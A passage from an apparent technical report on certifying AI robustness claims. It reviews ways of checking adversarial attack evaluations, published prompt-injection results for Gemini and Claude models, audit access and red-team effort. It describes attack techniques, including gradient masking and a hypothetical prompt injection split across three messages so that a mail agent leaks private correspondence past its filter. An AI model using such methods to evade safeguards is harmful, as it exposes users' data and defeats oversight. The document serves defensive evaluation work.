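The nearest equivalent for the mail agent is to switch off the filter and put the attacker's demand in the customer's own request. If the agent still doesn't forward the correspondence, it may be unable to forward anything, or the program that scores the attacks may have a bug. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, warn developers not to mistake a model's inability to follow instructions for security.

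Raising the limit on how much an attacker may change an image should never lower the attack's success rate, since an attacker who may move each pixel by 8 brightness levels can choose to move it by 4. If a report shows success falling from 40% to 35% when the limit doubles, the developer may have kept a step size that doesn't suit the new limit. A very small dip can be chance if the attack starts from random points. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve of accuracy against the size of the limit, extended until accuracy reaches zero. A smooth curve is reassuring but doesn't prove the attack was sound, because an attack that is equally poor at every limit also produces one.

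White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them. If random changes, an attack that uses only the model's outputs, or images made to fool a similar model beat the gradient attack, then the gradient attack needs repair, usually because of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images. They also recommend comparing the attacks image by image, since an average can hide cases where the weaker attack won. This check can miss a weak model whose defence uses randomness, because randomness defeats most gradient-free attacks too. Both kinds of attack can then fail while the white-box attack still does at least as well as the black-box one.

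The developer must run an attack until more steps and more restarts stop raising its success rate. If doubling the number of steps still raises it, the developer stopped too early. When each pixel of a photograph may change by about 8 brightness levels, white-box attacks generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps, whereas black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues mention cases that took a million white-box steps. They also cite earlier work in which at least ten random starting points proved effective. An attack that is stuck can also pass this check, as happens with the rounding classifier, where the results stop changing immediately.

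Finally, the developer should give results per input and count an input as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose one attack defeats a classifier on 300 of 1,000 photographs and another on 250, with 50 in common. A report that lists the attacks separately gives accuracies of 70% and 75%, and a reader could take 70% as the robust accuracy. But together the attacks defeat the classifier on 500 photographs, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%.

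The gap between attacks can be far larger than that. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested several broken defences with the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, which differ mainly in their loss. On defensive distillation, the first attack left 99% accuracy and the second left 0%. On a detector-based defence, the first left 3% and the second left 68%. Neither loss is better in general. Taking the worst result for each input removes the need to choose between them, but it doesn't account for attacks that nobody ran.

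Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest known defences, including Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, fail at least one. A certifier should therefore stop and investigate when a check fails, and go on to harder tests when every check passes.

### Indicators of attack failure

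The checks above compare results after the attacks have finished. Pintor and colleagues instead recorded what happened during each attack and defined a quantity that a program can compute for each of six known ways an attack can fail.

| Indicator | What sets it off | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the blocked step on the backward pass |
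| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | More steps, or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
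| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss |

For incomplete optimisation, the program keeps track of the best loss so far, $\hat L$, which here falls as the attack improves. After $n$ steps it computes how much of the total improvement came in the last ten:

$$D=\frac{|\hat L_n-\hat L_{n-10}|}{\max_i \hat L_i-\min_i \hat L_i}.$$

If the best loss fell from 4.0 to 2.0 over 100 steps and was 2.1 after step 90, $D$ is $0.1/2.0=5\%$. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack should have run longer.

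Silent success is probably the most embarrassing failure on the list. Pintor and colleagues found it in the projected gradient descent implementations of the four most-used attack libraries, which returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A developer could therefore make this mistake while following a respected library's instructions. When Pintor and colleagues reran the original test of the input-transformation defence described earlier, the attack found adversarial examples for 33% of the images and then discarded them.

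A certifier can use the transfer failure indicator to check a developer's claim that an attack was adaptive. If the developer removes a component that is hard to attack, attacks the simplified system, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the full system, the indicator counts how often the attack worked only on the simplified version. A high count means that the attack did not address the part of the defence that mattered. Pintor and colleagues admit that they can't automate the fix, because someone has to work out how to attack that part.

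The indicators worked well on defences that earlier researchers had broken. Repairing the attack faults that the indicators flagged cut accuracy under attack from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All. Two indicators still flagged faults for k-Winners-Take-All after the repairs, so the 9% is probably too high. No indicator flagged a fault for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one that kept 48% accuracy. Each of these tests used only 100 images.

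The results for six other defended classifiers, all published in leading conferences or journals, are harder to interpret. AutoAttack's gradient attacks failed on two to ten of ten images, depending on the classifier, even with no limit on the changes. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the published accuracies are unreliable. That goes a little further than the evidence, since they didn't produce stronger attacks that lowered those accuracies. The attacks clearly have a fault, but it may make little difference when changes are kept within the real limit.

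It would be a worse mistake to conclude that a model is robust because no indicator went off. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which removes known faults without proving that a program has no others. If no indicator goes off, the certifier knows only that the attack avoided six known faults, and a different attack might still succeed.

### Planting an adversarial example

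A medical laboratory that gets a negative result may run the same test on a sample known to be positive. If that sample also tests negative, the test doesn't work. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) apply this check to attacks in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They build a classifier that certainly has an adversarial example and check whether the developer's attack finds it.

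For each test image, they do the following:

1. Make many copies with changes well inside the limit, and one or more copies with changes exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the developer's classifier except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give the lightly changed copies one label and the copies at the limit another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the developer's attack on this new classifier, starting from the original image.
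5. Record whether the attack found any allowed change that alters the label.

The copies at the limit are the planted adversarial examples. Most of the original classifier's layers are still in place, so anything in them that blocked the attack before should block it again. In the rounding example, the tester would keep the rounding and train a new score that gives the wrong answer somewhere at the edge of the square. The gradient would still be zero, so the attack would miss the planted error. The same attack on the robust classifier would follow the slope and find the error.

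Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images. They applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of those evaluations failed.

One of those defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, and nobody had yet broken it. Its developers' attack found the planted example for 4% of the images, so Zimmermann and colleagues examined the code. They found that some of the network's internal settings kept changing while the attack ran. After they froze those settings and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the real classifier's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

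Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example has to get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector can pass this version if the detector rarely flags anything in the new setting, so in the inverted version the attack has to find an example that the detector flags. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both. The developers of one detector-based defence had reported 99% robust accuracy, but their attack scored 26% on the regular version and 63% on the inverted one. An attack on the classifier and the detector together reduced the accuracy to below 12%.

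Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct one. When the classifier had mislabelled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't catch this because the new classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes succeeded on more than 75% of images. A certifier should always ask for the success rate of random changes, since a developer can make the test easier by planting more examples.

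An attack with a failing score can still break a defence. Four of the improved attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined had done so, although they also scored below 95%. A low score therefore undermines a developer's claim that a defence survived the attack, but if the attack succeeded, the score only suggests that a better one exists. A pass shows that the attack can find one artificial weakness in a similar classifier, but the real weaknesses may be harder to find.

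The test is designed for classifiers whose last layer is a simple weighted sum, and it needs white-box access or a cooperative developer. It has no ready-made version for language models. As a rough substitute, a certifier could have an outsider train a copy of the mail agent to have one particular weakness, without telling the testers what it is. If their search program can't find that weakness, its failure against the real agent is little evidence that the agent is robust. A simpler control is to run the attacks on the agent with its defences removed.

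### The same attack from different libraries

A report that names its attack may still leave out which implementation, or piece of code, the developer used, and this detail is important. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks trained on two standard sets of photographs. Every attack gets the same budget, which counts both forward and backward passes.

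For each network, AttackBench draws a curve of the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each limit. An attack's "optimality" is higher the closer its own curve is to this one, and reaches 100% when the two coincide. AttackBench then ranks the attacks by their average optimality over all the networks.

One of AutoAttack's gradient methods scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on small colour photographs. The two versions had the same name and mathematics but differed in details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Two developers using different versions could each truthfully write that their classifier withstood this attack, but one statement would be much weaker evidence of robustness. The original *AttackBench* paper (2024) compared more than 800 configurations and found that very few attacks beat all the others.

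A certifier can use the ranking to reject poor implementations, but a high rank doesn't show that an attack suits a new defence. The score measures distance from the best attack tested so far, which may be far from the true worst case. It is also an average over networks that don't use the developer's defence.

### What the report must contain

The certifier can apply these checks only if the developer recorded enough detail about its attacks. The list below draws mainly on Carlini and colleagues' recommendations and extends them to cover agents.

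1. The exact version tested, and which defences were on.
2. The threat model, including the limits on changes, messages or queries.
3. Each attack's code or library version and all its settings, such as steps, step size, restarts and loss.
4. How each attack took each part of the defence into account.
5. Control runs, on the undefended model and with the limits removed.
6. Success rates at several limits.
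7. Success rates as the number of steps, queries or attempts grows.
8. Results from attacks of different kinds, including one without gradients and one prepared on another model.
9. A results file with one row per input and one column per attack.
10. The rule for scoring an attempt as a success.
11. Performance without an attack, including false alarms.

The results file is the easiest item for the developer to provide, because their software almost certainly produced it already. The certifier can use it to recompute the averages and combine the results of the attacks.

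The report must contain evidence for each item, not just an assurance, so a certifier can't simply count the items answered. The appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers every item on Carlini and colleagues' checklist, in about a line each. Some answers point to a figure or table that a reader can examine. But the answer to the item on a precise threat model mostly lists things that the defence doesn't contain, such as a detector, and sets no limits on the attacker.

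### Google's and Anthropic's published results

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether planted text could make the Gemini models send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker. Their report is unusually detailed for a company testing its own product. Most readers see such results in a much shorter form, such as The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which summarises the prompt injection figures Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 5. The table compares what a certifier can learn from each. The article condenses a much longer document, so the right-hand column doesn't measure how much Anthropic disclosed.

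| Item | Shi and colleagues on Gemini | The Decoder on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and defences | Given; the tests leave out the extra safeguards in Google's products | Given, with and without two safeguards |
| Threat model | Given, with two levels of access | Planted text; attacker's knowledge not given |
| Attack code and settings | Methods, batch sizes and query counts | Not given |
| How attacks allowed for the defence | Attacks optimised with each defence running; few details per defence | Not given |
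| Control runs | Undefended model | Model without the safeguards |
| Several limits | One planted text at a time | Not given |
| Success as effort grows | Queries used to find the best text; a curve for one simple attack | One point, after 15 attempts |
| Different kinds of attack | Three search methods, plus texts prepared on the undefended model | Not given |
| Results per input | Average for the best single text | Not given |
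| Scoring rule | Given | Not given |
| Performance without an attack | Given for several defences | Not given |

The control run in the Gemini report is convincing evidence that the attack code works against an undefended model. For each kind of data targeted, at least one of the three search methods found a text that worked against undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test conversations. This does not establish that the code works once a defence is added.

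Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences in one scenario against fixed attacks, which they prepared on the undefended model, and adaptive attacks, which they optimised against the defended model. Each figure below is the highest success rate among the three search methods.

| Defence added to Gemini 2.0 | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of prompt injection in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
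| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded less often than fixed ones against the filter and against the classifier that sees the retrieved text. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the text that worked as a fixed attack, so the success rate is at least 99.8% against the filter and 68.2% against the classifier. A reader who trusted only the adaptive results would think the classifier stopped 85% of attacks. The adaptive version did worse in eight of the 24 pairs of defence and search method. Shi and colleagues report this openly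 and suspect something like gradient masking.

If so, the 3.0% in the last row deserves the same suspicion. It may reflect a strong defence, or a search that the defence disrupted. The most successful search method against that classifier found its best text after 540 queries, roughly 10 to 20 rounds at the batch sizes Shi and colleagues used. A certifier would want to know how much longer the search continued after that without improving. Shi and colleagues caution that the classifiers and the warning are probably better suited to their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the agent, than to a more complex attack.

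More access to a model should never hurt an attacker, but the results for Gemini 2.5 fail this check. Google trained the model to resist these attacks. In a calendar scenario left out of that training, a method that saw only the model's answers succeeded 94.6% of the time. Of two search methods that used the model's output probabilities, one succeeded 59.6% of the time and the other never succeeded. The second search method's complete failure is very weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 is robust.

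An appendix suggests that one of the probability-based methods had trouble because its score didn't reliably predict whether an attack would succeed. For example, the score penalised harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks, and the average could be high even when the model was unlikely to write one crucial word. Certifiers need this kind of information, but few developers publish it about their own attacks.

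For each method, the developer's report gives the success rate of the best single text, on the assumption that the attacker sends only one. But someone writing to the mail agent can send several. If ten texts each work in 10% of conversations, together they might work in anywhere from 10% to 100% of them. The certifier can't work out the combined rate without the results for each conversation, which the report leaves out.

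The Decoder's headline figure for Opus 5 is an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios with two safeguards running. Without the safeguards, the rate is 3.7%. This is a weak control, because attacks that rarely succeed against the unprotected model provide little evidence of what the safeguards add. Anthropic could strengthen it by showing that the same attacks regularly succeed against another model.

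The denominator of the 3.7% figure is also unclear. It can't be the 129 scenarios, because four of them would be 3.1% and five would be 3.9%. The figure may be a share of attempts, in which case the share of scenarios with at least one successful attempt could be higher.

According to the article, an attacker has to beat both safeguards "independently". As with the mail company's filter, only a joint attack on both could show whether their failures are unrelated.

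In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The improvement may well be real, but 15 attempts are few. In Deep and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, some defences held for more than 200 rounds before they leaked nearly everything. A certifier should ask for the attack success rate after 1, 15, 150 and 1,500 attempts, and check whether it levels off.

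Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its summary that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation reported, though it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. It also says that the tests of the model as an agent left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, so they apply to the model and not the whole product. But Opus 5.5 could match or beat Opus 5 either because both models are robust or because the attacks were too weak to work on either. To tell which, a certifier would need the success rates themselves and a control that the same attacks can defeat.

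## The certifier's own attacks

Suppose the mail company's report passes every check just described. Its search program sent each test mailbox up to 100 messages, the most the threat model allows, and looked for the single message that did the most harm. The company's staff had assumed that an attack is a single message, both when they built the filter and when they tested it. An outsider reads the filter's design, notices that it screens one message at a time, and splits an instruction across three messages. Each message passes the filter, but the agent reads the whole thread and leaks the correspondence.

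The company tested the right system, allowed the right attacks, chose representative mailboxes and reported honestly. Its only false assumption was that its search would have found a failure if one existed. The certifier can't test that assumption by checking the attacks the company ran, because those checks only show that the attacks did what their designers intended. The people who designed a defence are also badly placed to imagine attacks it doesn't stop, so someone else has to try to break it.

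### Four levels of examination

A certifier can examine a robustness claim at four levels, each of which takes more work than the one before.

| Examination | Access needed | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Documentation | Missing settings, contradictory figures, claims wider than the tests | Figures that are consistent but wrong |
| Recomputing the results from logs | Full logs of inputs, outputs and scores | Errors in arithmetic or scoring, bad results left out of the report | Tests that are missing from the logs too |
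| Rerunning the attacks | The attack code and the system on sale, plus white-box access if the attacks used gradients | Results that don't recur, or that belong to another version | Attacks the developer never tried |
| Designing new attacks | The system on sale and a full description of the defence, ideally with its internal scores | Failures the developer missed | Failures the certifier missed as well |

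Reading the logs can change a result substantially. Say the mail company's scoring program counts a leak only if the agent's reply repeats a sentence from the mailbox word for word. The certifier reads a random 200 of the 992 replies scored as safe and finds 6 that paraphrase a private letter. That suggests about 30 missed leaks in all, which would raise the attack success rate from 0.8% to nearly 4%. The certifier should also compare the number of messages in the logs with the server's own count, in case the company left out a whole series of tests.

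In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors rerun a sample of the leading AI companies' own tests. They expect this to expose companies that report only favourable results. They also want auditors to check that the model tested is the one customers get. But a rerun repeats the company's attack, so it will be weak if the original was.

Only new attacks could have uncovered the three-message trick. It makes sense to run them last, because a certifier who finds that the report contradicts its own logs can stop there and avoid paying attackers.

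### What each kind of access permits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because querying the system gives concrete evidence about the system and how it would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what further access adds.

| What the certifier can do | What this allows |
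|---|---|
| Send inputs and see outputs | Test sets, attacks by hand, searches without gradients, attacks prepared on another model |
| See the probabilities of possible outputs | Searches guided by how close the model came to a harmful answer |
| Compute gradients | Gradient attacks, alone or combined with other kinds |
| Read and change internal states | Attacks on those states, and study of what the model represents |
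| Train the model further | A search for harmful abilities that earlier training only suppressed |
| Read code, documentation and internal results | Tests aimed at whatever the developer left out |

An attack on internal states changes the numbers inside the model directly, rather than through the input. Such attacks are easier to find, and Casper and colleagues argue that a model which resists them deserves more confidence. A successful attack gives the certifier a lead to follow up, but it doesn't yet establish a failure, because there may be no message that would put the model into that state.

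Their case for white-box access is very strong for image classifiers, where the best attacks follow gradients, but less clear for language models. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods compete well there, and Nasr and colleagues later broke most of the twelve defences they tested without seeing any weights. For the mail agent, the most useful extra access is probably a description of how the filter works, the filter's score for every message, and a switch to turn it off. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only black-box access can't study a filter separately from the rest of the system.

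Developers worry, with some reason, that deeper access will leak their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that even output probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture. They recommend safeguards that other industries use, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of everything the evaluator does, and document rooms on the developer's premises.

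Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator sends a program to the developer's servers. The program can run any computation on the model but can't copy the weights out. In their comparison, this allows every technique that full white-box access does, except copying the weights. Building such an interface is still a research problem, because some results that look harmless would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights.

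A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor, could protect both sides by hiding the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Hiding the tests matters as much as hiding the model, because if the mail company can watch the certifier's attacks as they happen, it can block those messages without fixing the weakness.

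### How much effort is enough

"We tried to break it and failed" could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. Outside testers have begun to report their effort in units that let readers compare it with the effort a real attacker might make.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures an attacker's effort in hours. Each member of a red team (people hired to attack the system) tries to get a set of forbidden requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent. Bans would use up the testers' time, so nobody is banned during the test, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban the system would have imposed. If an attack takes 6 hours and would have led to three bans, and a separate test finds that opening a new account takes 2 hours, the attack counts as 12 hours.

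That measure only works if the testers are at least as good as the attackers the claim covers. Clymer and colleagues require red-team members who are more competent on average than the people the safeguards must stop, with comparable resources and a good reason to try hard. Their safeguards only have to stop novices with less than $30,000. A certificate that covers professional criminals would need much better testers.

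FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses money instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak (one that works for almost any forbidden request) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This is a good way to state a clean result, since a buyer can compare the amount with what an attacker stands to gain. For example, a burglar might not spend $14,000 to read one family's mail, but a company could easily spend that much to spy on a competitor.

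Time is often the scarcest resource. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. But the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses and usually can't build new methods or repeat failed tests. Their paper is about tests for dangerous abilities, but the point applies at least as strongly to adaptive attacks, which someone has to invent. After a product's release, 1,000 people who each spend an hour attacking it put in as much time as one tester working full-time for 25 weeks.

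Short deadlines also affect what testers look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that testers who were short of time sometimes returned to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce. They may have left harder kinds untested. A certifier could avoid this by giving each tester a different part of the system to attack, and by paying more for a new kind of failure than for another example of a known one.

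The certifier should fix its stopping rule before it starts. For the mail agent, the rule might be:

1. Three testers work for at least 20 days each and send at least 50,000 messages in total.
2. If any tester's best result improved in the last 5 days, testing continues for another 5, up to a maximum of 20 extra days.
3. Testing ends early only if an attack breaks the claim and does so again on fresh mailboxes.

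Without such a rule, a certifier who is tired, or whose client has a launch date, can stop when it is convenient and report a clean result. The rule also protects the developer from a certifier who might otherwise keep extending the test until an attack succeeds.

The minimum matters more than the extension because a lack of recent progress is poor evidence that an attack will make no further progress. Deep and colleagues' defences leaked very little for a long time and then failed suddenly.

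Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Testers running adaptive attacks can pre-register the budget, the stopping rule and the definition of a leak, but not the attacks themselves, because they have to adjust those to what they learn.

### What outside testers do now

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before release. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether all this is sufficient. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer gathered. An outsider who only assesses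 the developer's evidence may never attack the system.

The AI Security Institute's own attackers have found safeguards getting harder to break. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a fortyfold increase. The institute bases that figure on two models released six months apart and limits it to certain kinds of malicious request. Its attackers still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

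In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, the speaker explains that developers have worked hard to prevent some kinds of misuse and much less on others, so a model can look very robust in its developer's report and then produce toxic text for members of the public within hours of release. A certifier who tested only the best-defended kind of request would therefore overestimate the model's robustness. Robustness also varied between developers. The testers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others.

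Large public competitions bring in many more attackers. The AI Security Institute reports that an exercise with the security firm Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in agents. It doesn't give the number of attempts, and many of the 62,000 may be variations on a few ideas. Competitions are good at showing that a claim is false but less useful for supporting one, because the organisers can't easily tell how hard anyone attacked a system that nobody broke.

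Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of whole companies. Their cost estimates are, by their own account, very uncertain.

| Assurance | Duration | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything that takes sophisticated methods to bring out |
| Moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Problems in parts not sampled; skilled fraud |
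| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

They recommend limited assurance as the starting point for all frontier developers and moderate assurance soon for the most advanced. By their own description, a limited audit would miss the sophisticated methods that capable adaptive attackers use, so it couldn't support a claim about those attackers. A small firm like the mail company also couldn't pay $300,000 for each new version. It would need a much narrower examination of one claim about one agent.

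### AI systems as attackers

Automated attackers could lower these costs. AutoAdvExBench reported a low success rate against real research code, but given the later results described above, that rate probably understates what current agents can do.

A certifier can run such an attacker first and save its human testers for whatever the program fails to break. It can also run the same program with the same budget on every product, which makes the results easier to compare than those of different human teams.

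The developer may have the same program, though. If the mail company trained its agent against a particular attacker and the certifier then uses that attacker, a clean result mostly confirms that the training worked. The certifier needs an attacker that the developer hasn't trained against, and must give that attacker a description of the defence. It should also measure how often the attacker breaks defences known to be weak, because an attacker that breaks only one in eight will produce a clean result for most bad products.

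### The objection from repeatability

Many people who work on standards would resist giving open-ended attacks such an important role. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Certification needs procedures that a second competent certifier could repeat with the same result.
2. The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's ingenuity.
3. Certifiers differ in ingenuity, so they will sometimes reach different results on the same product.
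4. Adaptive attacks therefore can't be the basis of a certificate.

Two hypothetical certifiers, Ash and Birch, examine the mail agent separately, both following the stopping rule above. Ash's testers know the published attacks well, adapt them to the filter, find nothing, and are ready to sign. Birch's testers have broken several similar filters before. On the fourth day they think of splitting the instruction across three messages, and the agent leaks from most of the test mailboxes, so Birch refuses to sign.

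This is the disagreement expected under the objection, but it ends when Birch sends Ash the three messages, Ash tries them, and the agent leaks again. Repeating the attack takes none of the ingenuity needed to find it. A refusal based on an adaptive attack is therefore fully repeatable, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Ash's clean result is the main difficulty, because if Ash signed a statement that the agent withstands attack, Birch's discovery shows that the statement is false. A statement that three testers of a described standard sent 50,000 messages over 20 days and found no leak would still be true, and another certifier could check it against the logs. It is reasonable to demand that the procedure and the record be repeatable, but demanding that a search have a repeatable outcome would rule out any search that depends on skill.

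Leaving out adaptive attacks wouldn't help either. Ash and Birch could both run a fixed list of 1,000 prompts and agree that the agent passed, but they would both be wrong. The gradient attack on the rounding classifier is also repeatable if it always starts from the same point, but it fails every time.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make the objection more carefully. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for "specified robustness", and direct their criticism at claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. But the same criticism seems to apply to robustness claims about attackers, because "No message that the threat model allows will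 make the agent leak" is also a claim of absence, which a finite number of trials can't establish.

Something like the case of Ash and Birch has already happened. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, while AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. The two reports seem to conflict only if one forgets that FAR.AI's finding was limited to its own attacks and an estimated cost.

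The rest of the objection is about fairness. Two developers with equally good products could get different verdicts because one drew Ash and the other drew Birch. Certifiers can reduce this unfairness in several ways, but they can't remove it.

It would help most if every certifier ran the same minimum set of strong attacks, including search programs that use the defence's scores, before its testers tried attacks of their own. Ash and Birch should then agree on the results of the shared attacks, and the testers' own attacks could only add failures. Brundage and colleagues similarly want standardised procedures but regard loosely structured red-teaming as essential for finding new weaknesses. Developers will train against any minimum set that becomes public, so the organisation that maintains it has to keep changing it.

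Published logs would let others judge how good the open-ended part was. A reader of Ash's log could see that nobody tried more than one message at a time, and ask for that to be tested. In one of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the organisers released all 38,961 attacks. But complete logs also help attackers. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, reports that the AI Security Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A certifier could give its full logs to an oversight body immediately and publish them once the developer has fixed the weaknesses.

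Certifiers can also measure their attackers' skill. Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-example test checks an attack, and the same idea works for people. Suppose an outside body prepares ten agents, each with a different hidden weakness, and gives both teams the usual 20 days. If Birch's testers find nine of the weaknesses and Ash's find three, a clean result from Ash deserves much less weight than one from Birch. The body might require a team to find at least seven before it may do this work. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so the score is better for comparing teams than for predicting how many real weaknesses a team will miss. The body would also need new agents for each round, because testers tell each other what they found.

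Computer security has faced this problem for decades. Two teams of experts hired to break into a system in a penetration test will often find different ways in, but companies and regulators still accept such tests as evidence. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, evaluators run set checks and also search for vulnerabilities. The standard rates an attack's difficulty by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs, and the evaluators test whether the product resists attacks up to a stated level of difficulty.

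The precedent shows that certification and ingenuity can be combined, but not that the combination would work equally well for AI. Evaluators of ordinary software can draw on long catalogues of known weaknesses, whereas attacks on language models have only a few years of history and change quickly, so ratings of their difficulty would be less reliable.

### Who pays, who picks the attackers and who may publish

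If the mail company pays the certifier, the certifier has a reason to find little, even when its fee doesn't depend on the verdict, because it would like to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated trouble in other industries. They want auditors to avoid relying on any one client for a large share of their income, and other fields set the benchmark at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that auditors may find this hard to meet. For high assurance, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from the paper's proposal, but these particular rules would restrict auditors more than help them.

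The choice of certifier matters even if every certifier is honest. Suppose that each one has a 60% chance of finding the agent's weakness, and that they search independently. A developer that hires one certifier has a 40% chance of an undeserved clean result. A developer that can hire up to three in turn and keep quiet about refusals has a chance of

$$1-0.6^3\approx 78\%.$$

An oversight body could prevent this by assigning certifiers, or by making developers disclose every certifier they have engaged. The certifier should choose the testers and methods itself. Experts in attacking AI systems are scarce and many have worked for the developers, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees fill narrow technical roles but not lead the audit.

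Outside assessments are mostly done under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues say that developers can considerably influence their timing, scope and publication. They propose that the company be able to correct factual errors in a draft but not control the conclusions, and that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason. For the mail agent, the contract should let the certifier announce a refusal to certify as freely as a pass, but the certifier should withhold the details of a working attack until the company has had a fixed time to repair the agent.

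These rules may make the company less willing to disclose possible vulnerabilities. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from conventional security that treating red-teaming as an audit can have this effect. An engineer at the mail company might tell a friendly tester where the filter is weakest but hesitate to tell someone who can refuse the certificate. The contract should therefore require the company to hand over its list of known weaknesses before the certifier's testers begin.

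## What a clean result proves statistically

Suppose the certifier has now run its own attacks on the mail agent and none succeeded. Its logs are complete, its code passed the control runs, and its testers followed the stopping rule. The certifier must still decide how much evidence of robustness the clean result provides, preferably as a number.

### Zero successes in 1,000 attempts

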